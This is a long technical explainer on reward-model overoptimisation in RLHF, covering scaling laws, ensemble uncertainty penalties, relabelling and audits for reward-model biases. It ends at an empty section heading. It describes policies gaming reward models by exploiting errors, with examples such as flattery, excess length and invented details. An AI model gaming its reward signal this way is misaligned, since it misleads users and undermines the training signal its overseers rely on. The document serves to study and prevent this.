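# Handling reward-model errors in RLHF: penalising uncertainty or collecting new labels

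## How a reward model fails during training, and the two remedies

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give responses that people prefer. It is used when nobody can write down a rule for what makes a response good. People compare pairs of responses, a second neural network learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to give responses that this network scores highly. The method became prominent with OpenAI's InstructGPT in 2022.

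The reward model learns from a limited set of comparisons and scores some responses wrongly. Training tends to push the language model towards responses that the reward model overrates, because it rewards them as much as responses that deserve the same score. Engineers can deal with this in two main ways. They can either keep the language model away from responses on which the reward model is uncertain, or let it produce them, collect new human judgements on them, and correct the reward model.

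### The loop

RLHF starts from a language model that has already learned from human-written demonstrations. In reinforcement learning terms, this model is a policy, which defines a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. Engineers sample two responses to the same prompt and ask a person or an AI judge which is better. The answer is a preference label. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example from a public dataset. Asked who the South African president is, one model replied only "Jacob Zuma", while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The rater preferred the second answer, which was more up to date but also longer and more cautious. The label doesn't show which of these features led to the choice.

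To turn labels into scores, engineers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. It gives each response y to a prompt x a hidden reward r(x, y), and makes the chance that a rater prefers y₁ to y₂ depend only on the gap between their rewards:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A gap of 0 means an even split, a gap of 1 means about 73% of raters choose the higher-scoring response, and a gap of 3 means about 95% do. The reward model is typically a language model with its output layer replaced by one that returns a single number. Training adjusts the model to make the observed labels as probable as possible under the formula. Liu and colleagues point out that only differences between scores matter, since adding 5 to every score leaves every predicted preference unchanged.

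In the next stage the policy samples responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimisation (PPO), makes high-scoring responses more probable. The usual objective is

average score − τ × KL(current policy ‖ starting policy)

The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the starting policy. It is the average, over responses sampled from the current policy, of the logarithm of the ratio of each response's probability under the current policy to its probability under the starting policy. It is zero if the policy has not changed. The KL penalty is the divergence multiplied by a coefficient τ, and it is subtracted from the reward.

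Best-of-n sampling optimises against the reward model without training the policy. It draws n responses from the starting policy and returns the one with the highest score. Researchers like it for experiments because they can compute its KL divergence from n alone, as log n − (n − 1)/n. With the natural logarithm, this is about 1.8 nats for n = 16 and 5.9 nats for n = 1,000.

### Why training leaves the labelled data behind

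Raters first label responses from the starting policy. After enough updates, the policy produces responses that the starting policy would almost never have written. Raters have not compared any responses like these, so the reward model has to extrapolate to score them. Coverage, the extent to which the labelled data contain responses like those the policy now produces, falls as optimisation proceeds. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) measures the loss of coverage with a chi-square divergence between the policy's prompt-response pairs and the reward model's training data, which is large when the policy often produces pairs that are rare in those data. The paper splits this divergence into a part due to changed prompts and a part due to the changed policy. The policy part grows during training even if the prompts stay the same.

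Once the policy produces responses that the reward model's training data doesn't cover, the reward model's errors do harm even if it scores these responses too low as often as too high. Optimisation makes the policy produce more of the overrated responses and fewer of the underrated ones, so the errors on its outputs come to be mostly overestimates.

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that a much larger first batch of labels would not, in general, solve the problem. A reward model of limited capacity cannot match human preferences everywhere, and the fit that works best on the starting policy's responses differs from the one that works best on the current policy's responses. Even unlimited labels on the starting policy's responses would only bring the model closer to the first fit. In their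 toy task, which used a bumpy reward surface in two dimensions and a reward model with four hidden units, the reward model ranked the initial policy's samples well, but its accuracy dropped quickly once the policy moved, and true reward rose and then fell. The argument assumes that the reward model is too simple to represent human preferences exactly. A network that could do so would avoid the problem in the limit of infinite data, which is never available in practice.

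Ackermann and colleagues mention collecting new labels on the current policy's outputs as one remedy, but consider it expensive and slow. They instead reweight the old labels, giving more weight to pairs that the current policy would be likely to produce. On a summarisation task with a one-billion-parameter model, up to two rounds of reweighting raised the win rate against reference summaries from 62.9% to 73.6%, as judged by a larger reward model. Reweighting probably doesn't account for most of this gain. In a separate comparison with one random seed, standard training reached 59.6% and the full method 71.7%, but keeping the original reward model and only measuring the KL penalty from a more recent policy reached 67.5%. Reweighting also can't supply information about kinds of response that are missing from the old data.

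### Measuring the damage

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first systematic measurements of the problem. Such measurements had been too expensive because detecting a fall in true reward takes a great many human judgements at every stage of training. They replaced the humans with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the true reward. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. Smaller "proxy" reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, were trained on 90,000 of these labels, and the rest served as a test set. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and recorded the proxy and gold scores throughout training.

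The proxy score kept climbing while the gold score rose, peaked and declined. The part of training past the peak is overoptimisation. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, and R for the gold score relative to the starting policy, two simple curves fitted the results:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are fitted constants that depend on the reward model and its data. Roughly, α sets how fast optimisation produces gains early on, and β sets how fast those gains erode. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/2β and falls to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and falls to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. The best-of-n curve passed a proper test, because the researchers chose its form using data up to n = 1,000 and then predicted results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement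 learning curve has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably fails near there, as the researchers acknowledge.

Gao and colleagues attribute β mostly to responses outside the reward model's training data. In their example, longer answers were better throughout the labelled data, so the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Selecting on random noise in the scores, by contrast, makes the true gain smaller than the gain in proxy score but, under simple assumptions about the noise, never turns the true gain into a loss.

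Larger reward models had a smaller β. More labels also helped once there were about 2,000 (below that, reward models barely beat chance), but no simple formula described the effect. The KL penalty stopped the policy earlier on the same curve and did not improve the gold score at any given distance, although Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning required a much larger KL distance than best-of-n for the same gain, so a safe distance for one method can't be used to set a safe distance for the other.

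It was unclear how the peak depends on the number of labels until Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the design in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. In their theory, the attainable gain grows like √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. Once K exceeds log M, increasing it further doesn't raise the attainable gain and risks overoptimisation, so the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of labels. In their main experiment, the best gold score followed √log M closely (R² = 0.992), but plain log M fit almost as well (0.990).

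This growth is slow, since going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √log M by only 40%. But the theory covers only pairs chosen in advance, without knowledge of the rewards. It also treats the rewards of different responses as independent, so a label gives no information about responses outside the labelled set. Aouad and colleagues leave adaptive label collection to future work. The slow growth therefore limits the benefit of collecting more labels on pairs chosen in advance, but it need not apply to labels collected on the policy's current responses during training.

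Both studies also treat another reward model as the truth, and neither captures cases in which raters themselves prefer a response that is not what they actually want.

### Two remedies and two kinds of uncertainty

An uncertainty penalty leaves the reward model unchanged and subtracts from each score an amount that grows with the estimated uncertainty about that response. Uncertainty is often estimated by training several reward models for the same task, called an ensemble, and measuring how much they disagree. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) applied this idea to RLHF for language models. The KL penalty has a similar purpose but is less targeted, because it penalises distance from the starting policy whether or not the reward model's scores are reliable there.

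Relabelling changes the reward model instead. Raters compare the current policy's outputs, the reward model is retrained with the new labels included, and policy training continues. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their own curve. If α and β stay the same from round to round and the distances add up, dividing a total distance d into k rounds adds βd log k to the final gold score. They did not test those assumptions, and they expected the formula to fail for large k. Even on this estimate, repeated rounds do not recover any of the losses that α reflects, such as those from noisy scores.

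Both remedies can use the same estimate of a reward model's uncertainty. *RewardUQ* (2026), an ETH Zurich comparison of such estimates, describes using them as a penalty and to choose which pairs to label. For either use, it matters what the estimate measures, because "uncertainty" can mean two quite different things.

A reward model's uncertainty can come from missing data (epistemic uncertainty) or from disagreement among raters (often called aleatoric uncertainty). When data is missing, the model has seen few responses like the one it is scoring, and the members of an ensemble extrapolate differently. Disagreement among raters is common. Coste and colleagues put typical agreement between human annotators at 60 to 75%, so they flipped 25% of the labels in some of their experiments. New labels reduce the uncertainty from missing data but not the disagreement. For example, if the true rewards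 of two responses differ by 0.4, the Bradley-Terry formula implies that about 60% of raters will choose the better one. The reward model can estimate that proportion only roughly from ten labels and precisely from ten thousand, but the raters still split 60 to 40.

A labelling scheme that doesn't separate the reward model's uncertainty from disagreement between raters will keep paying for judgements on matters of taste, and a penalty that doesn't separate them will suppress responses simply because people differ about them. Telling the two apart requires several raters for the same item. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses four public datasets with several annotations for each comparison, including HelpSteer2 and MultiPref. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) computes the model's uncertainty from the spread of an ensemble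 and rater disagreement from the spread of the annotations.

### Four responses: an invented example

The numbers below are invented and describe four possible responses to one prompt. The estimate is the reward model's score, the spread is the uncertainty in that score from missing data, and the truth is the reward that a very large panel of raters would reveal.

| Response | Estimate | Spread | Estimate minus spread | Truth |
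|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| B | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| C | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.4 |
| D | 1.5 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 0.1 |

With D left out for now, plain optimisation picks B, which has the highest estimate but a true reward of only 0.2. Ranking by estimate minus spread picks A, which has a true reward of 1.0. A wins narrowly, by 0.9 to 0.8, and B would have won again if only half the spread had been subtracted. The penalty also passes over C, the best of the three responses, because C is as unfamiliar as B and the spread does not show which of the two is good.

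Suppose instead that raters compare B and C with A until the reward model scores both about right. B's score falls to 0.2, C's rises to 1.4, and optimisation picks C. C beats A by only 0.4, which means raters prefer it about 60% of the time. If direct votes were the only evidence, it would take about 70 of them for a 95% chance that the majority favours C. A real reward model does not need 70 votes on every pair, because it also learns from similar comparisons.

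A further candidate, D, has an estimate that is far too high and a small spread, as happens when all members of an ensemble make the same mistake (a shared error). *RewardUQ* calls a prediction "confident false" when the ranges around two scores do not overlap and their order is wrong, which is the case for D against A. The penalised rule now picks D, whose true reward of 0.1 is even lower than that of B, the choice the rule was meant to avoid. A heavier penalty does not help, because A and D have the same spread and lose the same amount. A penalty works only if large errors come with large uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* states this assumption openly, and D violates it.

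Relabelling also misses the error in D's estimate at first. If raters label the most uncertain responses, they label B and C, whose estimates move to 0.2 and 1.4. D's estimate stays at 1.5, which is now the highest, so the policy shifts to producing D. A second round of labels, collected on the policy's own output, therefore includes D. Raters prefer A and C to D, its estimate drops to about 0.1, and optimisation returns to C.

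The recovery depends on the raters seeing what is wrong with D. If the flaw were one they tend to miss, such as a false premise in a fluent explanation, the new labels would confirm D's high score, and neither remedy would correct it.

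## Finding out where the reward model is wrong

Engineers running RLHF don't have the true rewards listed in the invented example, so they can't see whether the policy is exploiting responses like B, where the reward model is uncertain, or responses like D, where it is confidently wrong. To find out, they can collect a few hundred labels on the current policy's outputs before choosing a remedy.

### Fresh labels on the current policy's outputs

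The audit uses prompts from the same source as the old comparisons, so that any change in accuracy comes from the policy, not the prompts. Engineers sample two responses to each prompt from the current policy, have raters compare them without seeing the scores, and count how often the reward model scores the preferred response higher. They compare this accuracy with the reward model's accuracy on old comparisons held out of its training, because the comparisons it trained on would overstate its accuracy. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) found that reward models learn to reward superficial differences between responses and memorise the training pairs that don't fit this pattern. On unfamiliar responses, they rely on the superficial differences.

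The number of comparisons depends on the accuracy p that engineers expect and the margin of error m that they will accept. For 95% confidence it is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

For an accuracy of 60% and a margin of 5 percentage points, the formula gives 3.84 × 0.24 / 0.0025, or about 369 comparisons. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, assume five minutes per comparison, so the audit would take one rater about 31 hours. Cutting the margin to 3 points raises the number to 1,025. The formula assumes independent comparisons, so each pair should have its own prompt. A separate estimate for coding or medical questions would need 369 comparisons of that type.

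The drop in accuracy can be large enough for an audit of 369 comparisons to detect. Gleave and Irving reproduce figures from an earlier summarisation study by Stiennon and colleagues, in which a 1.3-billion-parameter reward model agreed with raters on 67.5% of pairs from a policy trained only on demonstrations, but on only 57.4% of pairs from a policy of the same size trained with human feedback. For a 6.7-billion-parameter reward model, agreement fell from 69.7% to 62.3%. The audit would detect the ten-point drop about 97% of the time and the seven-point drop about 80% of the time.

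Accuracy can fall even if the reward model's scores are as reliable as before. A trained policy may give two very similar responses to a prompt, and raters split more evenly on such pairs, so even a perfect reward model would match fewer of their choices. If the reward model's scores are right, its expected accuracy is the Bradley-Terry probability that the rater picks the higher-scoring response, averaged over all pairs. When the observed accuracy is 60%, an expected accuracy of 62% means that the pairs are simply close, while 75% means that the reward model is giving large score gaps to responses that raters find hard to separate.

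Comparing two responses from the current policy can also miss an error. If the policy has learned to flatter the user in every response, both responses in each pair contain flattery, so the comparison can't reveal that raters dislike it. Some comparisons should therefore pair a current response with one from the starting policy. These pairs also show whether training has improved the responses.

### Whether uncertainty marks the errors

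The same labels can test the uncertainty estimate. Each member of an ensemble gives a score gap for each pair, and the spread of these gaps is the ensemble's uncertainty about the comparison. If the estimate is useful, the spread should tend to be larger on pairs that the reward model gets wrong. This can be measured by the chance that a randomly chosen wrong pair has a larger spread than a randomly chosen right pair, which is 50% for a useless estimate. If the reward model is 60% accurate, 369 comparisons contain about 148 wrong pairs and 221 right ones, so a result between 44% and 56% could easily be luck.

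Raters often contradict the reward model by chance when two responses are nearly equal. If the spread happens to be larger on such pairs, it will seem to predict errors even if it is useless. Engineers can reduce this effect by comparing pairs the model ranked wrongly with pairs it ranked correctly that have similar score gaps.

Gleave and Irving used artificial labels so that they would know the true preference probability for every pair of summaries. They trained one reward model on a full set of human comparisons and treated its predicted probabilities as the truth. They then trained ensembles on labels drawn from those probabilities. Each ensemble member started as a copy of the same pretrained language model, with a new random output layer and its own random selection of the data. They could then measure the ensemble's error directly, as the KL divergence between the true and predicted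 probabilities.

The rank correlation between this error and the variance across members was 0.25 with 3 members and only 0.36 with 42, which accounts for about 13% of the variance in the error ranks. If engineers set aside the more uncertain half of the pairs at a correlation of 0.36, that half would contain about 62% of the pairs with above-median error, assuming error and variance across members are roughly jointly normal after rescaling. A random half would contain about 50%.

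The variance was no more useful for choosing what to label. Gleave and Irving used it to select 4,096 human comparisons, each time taking the most uncertain of 16 random candidates, and the resulting reward model was no more accurate than one trained on randomly chosen comparisons. Yet the ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated, so a summary with a predicted 70% chance of winning won about 70% of the time. A reward model's overall error rate can therefore be predicted accurately even when its uncertainty estimates don't help much in finding which scores are wrong.

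Small ensembles also estimate variance poorly. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) gives the relative error of a variance estimated from K members as √(2/(K − 1)), which is about 71% for five members and 22% for 42. The correlation was still weak with 42 members, so noise is unlikely to be the main reason for it. Gleave and Irving suspect that the members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model. They did not test ensembles built from separately pretrained models, and their experiments covered a single task with models of at most 1.3 billion parameters.

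*RewardUQ* covers newer models, up to 32 billion parameters, and compares four ways of estimating uncertainty:

- An ensemble of small networks reads the output of one language model, whose own weights stay fixed.
- An ensemble of adapters adds several small sets of trainable weights throughout the language model, and each set gives its own score.
- Monte Carlo dropout switches off random parts of one network's final representation many times and measures how much the score changes. The score comes from a policy trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from preference labels without a separate reward model.
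- A Bayesian linear layer, also on top of a fixed language model, computes its uncertainty from a formula. The uncertainty is large for combinations of features that are rare in the training comparisons.

Each method puts a range around every score. Write T and F for the numbers of comparisons that the reward model gets right and wrong, and CT and CF for the confident ones in each group, whose ranges do not overlap. The main metric is then

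CT / (T + 0.2F) − CF / (F + 0.2T)

A reward model that gets 70 comparisons right and 30 wrong scores 0.32 if it is confident in 35 of the right ones and 6 of the wrong ones. If its ranges carry no information, so that it is confident in half of each group, it still scores 0.12 because the metric also rewards accuracy.

The Bayesian layer scored highest in most settings, but the ensemble of small networks beat it when both were trained on UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 62,000 comparisons. The choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method. The two methods that keep the language model fixed did much better starting from a Skywork reward model, which had already been trained on about 26 million preference pairs, than from a general-purpose Qwen 3 model. When they started from Qwen 3, they did worse than the adapters and dropout, which can adjust the language model's internal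 representations. Gains shrank as models grew, which the researchers attributed to overconfidence in the larger models.

These results are weaker evidence about RLHF than they seem. Part of the benefit of starting from Skywork is higher accuracy, which improves the metric even if the uncertainty estimates are no better. The test comparisons came from RewardBench, a fixed public benchmark, and the researchers deliberately left out reinforcement learning. An estimate that works on RewardBench may fail on the outputs of a policy trained for thousands of updates to get high scores, so engineers still need to test it on their own policy's outputs.

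*RewardUQ* also describes an implementation mistake that would spoil such a test. One ensemble member may score every response 5 points higher than another member does, yet agree with it on every comparison. The spread of their raw scores would be large but meaningless. The researchers prevent this by adding a term to the training loss that keeps scores centred on zero. Measuring the spread of score gaps, as in the test above, also avoids the problem.

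### Drift in length, format and flattery

Engineers can also compare the current policy's responses with the starting policy's on the same prompts and look for features that have become more common. Some are easy to count. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures length in characters and paragraphing in line breaks. Flattery requires judgement, for example about whether a response praises the user or endorses a user's false claim. An AI judge can assess the responses first, and a person can then spot-check its assessments.

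These features are worth checking even with a strong reward model. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) examined five high-quality reward models and found continuing problems with length, flattery and overconfidence, along with biases towards the styles of particular language models and the order of answers. A simple correction to the reward model's internal representations, using few labels, reduced some of these biases but not others.

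A policy that writes longer responses may be giving people what they want, so drift alone isn't evidence of an error. The audit labels can show whether the reward model favours length more than raters do. The test is to count how often the reward model favours the longer response in comparisons where it disagrees with the rater. If it favours length as often as raters do over the whole sample, the share will be half. With 148 disagreements, a share above about 58% indicates that the reward model favours length more than raters do. The same test works for bold text, lists or flattery if it includes only pairs in which one response has more of the feature.

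### Three kinds of error

Engineers can use the audit to sort the reward model's errors by what it would take to fix them. An *uncertain error* has high estimated uncertainty, like the overrating of response B in the example. A *shared error* has low estimated uncertainty, like the overrating of response D. A *label error* is a mistake that raters make consistently, so the reward model learns it from their labels even when training works correctly. Random slips by individual raters don't count as label errors here, because they average out as labels accumulate.

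| Kind of error | Sign in the audit | Uncertainty penalty | Relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain error | Raters contradict the score, and uncertainty is high | Can keep the policy away, but also keeps it away from good unfamiliar responses | Can correct the score |
| Shared error | Raters contradict the score, and uncertainty is low | Has no effect on it | Can correct the score once raters compare such responses with better ones |
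| Label error | Ordinary raters agree with the score, but more careful judges do not | Has no effect on it, unless uncertainty happens to be high | Repeats the error unless the labelling improves |

One label is weak evidence of a shared error, because many of the confident "errors" in an audit will be ordinary disagreement between raters. Engineers can send each confident disagreement to five new raters and judge it only by the new votes. Counting the original vote would tend to exaggerate the error, because that vote is why the pair was selected.

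Ensemble members can share errors because they usually see the same labels and often start from the same pretrained model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) traces some biases to that starting model. Hahami and colleagues cite an ensemble study by Eisenstein and colleagues that also found failures common to all members. Adding members with the same starting model and labels makes the estimate of their disagreement more precise, but it can't reveal an error they all agree on.

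Finding label errors takes better judges than the people who supplied the labels. A few dozen comparisons may be enough for a first look if specialists have time to check facts, run code or read the source document. Gleave and Irving describe an earlier project in which Ziegler and colleagues collected 60,000 comparisons of summaries and ended up with a policy that copied the opening sentences of each article. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that raters under time pressure had favoured copying as a quick sign of accuracy. More labels from the same raters under the same pressure would still have trained the reward model to favour copying.

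Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, point out that a reward model trained on an AI judge's labels inherits the judge's blind spots. If the same judge also labels the audit, the reward model will look accurate on the responses where both are wrong. At least part of the audit therefore needs labels from humans or from a judge that did not label the training data.

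### Searching for errors without an uncertainty estimate

An audit can show that the reward model is confidently wrong on many pairs without showing what those pairs have in common. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) automate the search for an explanation without using uncertainty estimates. They look for features of a text that raise the reward model's score but that a judge dislikes. They used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, as the judge in place of human raters.

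To test a feature, the researchers have another language model add it to a response while changing as little else as possible, for example by ending the response with "Hope this helps!". The feature counts as a bias if adding it raises the reward model's score on average and the judge prefers the edited version less than half the time. Because the two versions differ in little else, this test is more reliable than a correlation between scores and, say, length, which could arise because the longer responses were also better.

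The search for candidates begins with responses from six open-weight language models. A language model reads some of these responses with their scores and proposes features that are more common in the high-scoring ones. The program tests the proposals, keeps the most promising, asks for four variations on each, and repeats the cycle. In the main runs, it did this for five rounds, then tested the remaining features on new prompts, using three different models to make the edits.

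Wang and colleagues applied the method to an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model that led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time. They searched 20 topics and found 17 candidate biases, all in 7 of the topics. Ten of these biases passed a strict significance test on unseen prompts. One search started from spelling mistakes, which the reward model penalised, and led after several variations to triple spaces between words. In the last round of that search, triple spacing raised the reward model's score by 0.41 on average, but the judge preferred it in only 3% of pairs.

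The search also found an error that matters more for ordinary use. On questions about plausible but made-up events, the reward model scored answers higher when they included an uncited quotation from a named official. The researchers then wrote a broader test by hand, in which adding invented details raised the score by 2.52 on average, while the judge preferred the version with invented details about 16% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 2.52 predicts that about 93% of raters would choose that version.

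A large score gap from one reward model doesn't show whether an ensemble would share the error. Engineers could find out by running the edited pairs through their own ensemble. This would be particularly useful for anyone who follows the advice in *RewardUQ* to start from a Skywork reward model. *RewardUQ* used versions built on Qwen 3, while the model with the spacing bias was built on Llama 3.1, so the Qwen versions may or may not have the same biases. If the fixed language model that all the ensemble members use has these biases, the members could easily share them.

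The method's first proposals are limited to features that appear in some of the sampled responses, though later variations can move beyond them. When Wang and colleagues planted artificial biases in a reward model, the first round of proposals usually included even weak ones, as long as a good share of responses had the feature and a good share lacked it. They used only synthetic prompts and one family of reward models, and the method can't detect errors that the reward model shares with the judge. Some real biases can also be harmless in practice. For example, none of the sampled responses contained triple spaces, so a policy might never produce them during training or be rewarded for them. Sampling from the current policy instead of a mixture of open models would direct the search towards errors that the policy has already begun to exploit.

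*RewardExplainer* (2026), a later method, starts from human labels. It samples 50 preference pairs for each reward model and proposes explanations for the model's scores. It keeps an explanation as a possible bias only if the reward model contradicts a clear human preference on that pair and edits to the responses confirm the explanation in both directions. A fresh-label audit already produces the pairs this search needs. If the reward model were 60% accurate on 369 comparisons, the audit would provide about 148 disagreements to explain, all on responses from the current policy.

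## Penalising uncertainty: procedure, settings and failures

When an audit shows that the reward model's uncertainty tends to be high where its scores are wrong, engineers can subtract that uncertainty from the reward without collecting new labels. They usually combine the scores of an ensemble of reward models into a single cautious reward, then train the policy on it as usual.

### Training the ensemble

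Coste and colleagues trained five reward models that differed only in the random starting values of the output layer and the order of the training data. They trained each model on all the comparisons, because reward models trained on less data tend to be worse. Using four models instead of three noticeably improved results, but a fifth usually added little.

All five members started from the same pretrained language model, and Gleave and Irving suspected that this made ensembles too uniform. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested this by pretraining five T5 models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed within each size. They then fine-tuned each model five times per task, which gave them 25 reward models for each task and size.

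The 25 models had almost the same accuracy on held-out comparisons. For the largest summarisation models, it averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two of these models each picked the best of 16 summaries, they chose the same one only 40% of the time if they came from different pretraining runs and 57% if they shared one. Held-out accuracy doesn't measure how diverse an ensemble is, but engineers can check this by having every member pick the best of the same 16 responses and counting how often they agree.

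Few teams can afford to pretrain a large model five times. Starting the ensemble members from different public language models would be cheaper, although models trained on similar text may still make similar mistakes.

### Putting the scores on a common scale

Bradley-Terry training determines only the differences between scores, so each ensemble member's scores can include an arbitrary constant, which can differ between prompts. Averaging the members' scores is safe because the constants shift the average for every response to a prompt equally, but using their minimum or variance is not.

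Suppose one ensemble member scores two responses 1 and 2, and another scores them 6 and 5. The members disagree about which response is better, but by the same margin. The minimum of the two scores is 1 for the first response and 2 for the second, so the second member has no influence. The variance is 6.25 for the first response and 2.25 for the second, so a variance penalty would favour the second response for no good reason. If each member's scores are centred on zero, they become −0.5 and 0.5 for the first member and 0.5 and −0.5 for the second. Both responses then have the same minimum and variance.

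Eisenstein and colleagues centre the scores during training. With y⁺ for the preferred response and y⁻ for the other, the loss for each comparison is

−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) + η (r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))²

The first term fits the labels and depends only on the gap between the two scores. The added term depends only on their sum and is smallest when the sum is zero, so it fixes the constant without interfering with the fit to the labels. A small weight is enough, and they used η = 0.01. Reward models trained on ratings of single responses don't need the added term, because the ratings already fix the level of the scores.

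If the reward models already exist, engineers can use each one to score a few reference responses to each prompt, then subtract the average of those scores from the model's other scores for that prompt. This doesn't equalise the gaps each model puts between better and worse responses, so an overconfident model can still dominate the spread of scores across the ensemble.

### Combining the scores

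For k members with scores R₁ to Rₖ, Coste and colleagues compared three objectives:

Mean: R_mean = (1/k) Σ Rᵢ

Worst case: R_worst = min Rᵢ

Mean minus variance: R_pen = R_mean − λ × (1/k) Σ (Rᵢ − R_mean)²

The mean isn't conservative, because one ensemble member that badly overrates a response raises its average. The worst case avoids overrating a response as long as at least one member doesn't overrate it. It has no weight to tune, but a single unfairly low score gives a good response a low reward. The third objective uses all the scores, and λ sets how much disagreement between members lowers the reward.

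Suppose five members score response X 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2, and score response Y 1, 2, 2, 2 and 5. Y has the higher mean, 2.4 against 2.0, entirely because of the last member's score. The worst-case score is higher for X, at 1.8 against 1. The variances are 0.02 for X and 1.84 for Y, so X scores higher on the third objective only if λ is above about 0.22.

Some researchers subtract the standard deviation instead of the variance. It is easier to carry from one reward model to another. If all the scores double, the mean and the standard deviation double as well, but the variance quadruples, so a λ tuned for the old scores would be too heavy for the new ones. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, use

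R = R_mean − β(u − ū)

where u is the standard deviation of the members' scores for the response and ū is its average over all the responses sampled so far. A response with average uncertainty keeps its mean score, and one with less than average uncertainty gets a small bonus.

### Choosing the weight, the KL penalty and the stopping point

Coste and colleagues found that a weight of λ = 0.5 worked best for best-of-n sampling, but most reasonable values worked well. They used one family of models and one dataset, so engineers should check the weight on their own data. They can use the labels from an audit to recompute the combined score with several weights and see which agrees best with the raters, particularly on pairs that compare a current response with one from the starting policy. If the penalised reward often favours the old response where raters preferred the new one, the weight is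 too high.

The uncertainty penalty works best with a small KL penalty. When Coste and colleagues trained with PPO and no KL penalty, the two conservative objectives reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated it with no notable loss of performance. With a single reward model, a KL weight of 0.2 was needed to eliminate overoptimisation, and the policy's final gold score was much lower.

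Zhai and colleagues give one reason a KL penalty alone can be weak. The KL divergence averages the logarithm of a probability ratio over many responses, but for a single response that logarithm can be negative. If training has halved a bad response's probability, the logarithm is −0.69, and the response earns a bonus when the policy produces it. Zhai and colleagues therefore square the logarithm and optimise this term separately from the reward. Another weakness, according to Eisenstein and colleagues, is that the KL penalty measures distance from the starting policy even when the labelled responses came from other models. A policy can stay close to its starting point and still produce responses unlike any that the raters compared.

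Deciding when to stop training is harder. Coste and colleagues extended one experiment from 3,000 to 10,000 PPO steps, with 25% of the labels flipped and a KL weight of 0.01. The ensembles' gold scores stayed close to their peak, so the researchers concluded that early stopping was no longer necessary. Later results with human labels suggest that this conclusion cannot safely be generalised.

Engineers can watch the disagreement within the ensemble during training. In one comparison by Coste and colleagues, with noisy labels, disagreement grew about 2.5-fold when the policy maximised the mean reward and only about 20% when it maximised the mean minus 0.1 times the variance. A sharp rise suggests that the policy has moved to responses that the labels don't cover. But a flat curve is weak evidence of safety, because the policy is trained to keep disagreement low and can do so by finding errors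 that all members share.

The decision to stop should therefore be based on fresh human labels or an independent AI judge from outside the ensemble, as in the audit. Eisenstein and colleagues judged the policy with a larger reward model trained on the same preference data and with PaLM 2, a general language model that had not seen those data. With PaLM 2 as the judge, there were more cases in which the policy's win rate fell as the policy moved further from its starting point.

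### What five reward models achieved in 2023

The main early evidence for ensembles comes from Coste and colleagues, who used a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. They optimised by best-of-n with up to 12,500 responses per prompt. With clean labels, ensembles of five 44-million-parameter reward models improved the final gold score by about 30% over the average single reward model. With 25% of labels flipped, the improvement was about 75%.

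These percentages make the gain look larger than it was. With noisy labels, responses chosen by the mean-minus-variance ensemble had a higher gold score than those chosen by a single reward model on 58.2% of prompts. The figure was 58.3% for the worst-case ensemble and 57.8% for the plain mean, which has no penalty, so most of the benefit at this point came from averaging five noisy scores. The penalty did help at high n, where the mean's gold score had begun to fall and those of the conservative objectives had not.

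The penalty contributed more in reinforcement learning than in best-of-n. With 1.3-billion-parameter reward models and noisy labels, policies trained on the ensemble's plain mean beat those trained on single reward models 56.2% of the time, while policies trained on mean minus variance did so 63.1% of the time. With 7-million-parameter reward models, the figures were 50.8% and 59.0%. Individual comparisons varied by about 3 or 4 points, so the exact differences are uncertain, but mean minus variance had the higher win rate at both sizes. Reinforcement learning can push the policy much further from the labelled data than best-of-n can, which gives the policy more opportunity to exploit a single faulty reward model in the ensemble.

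### Errors that all the members share

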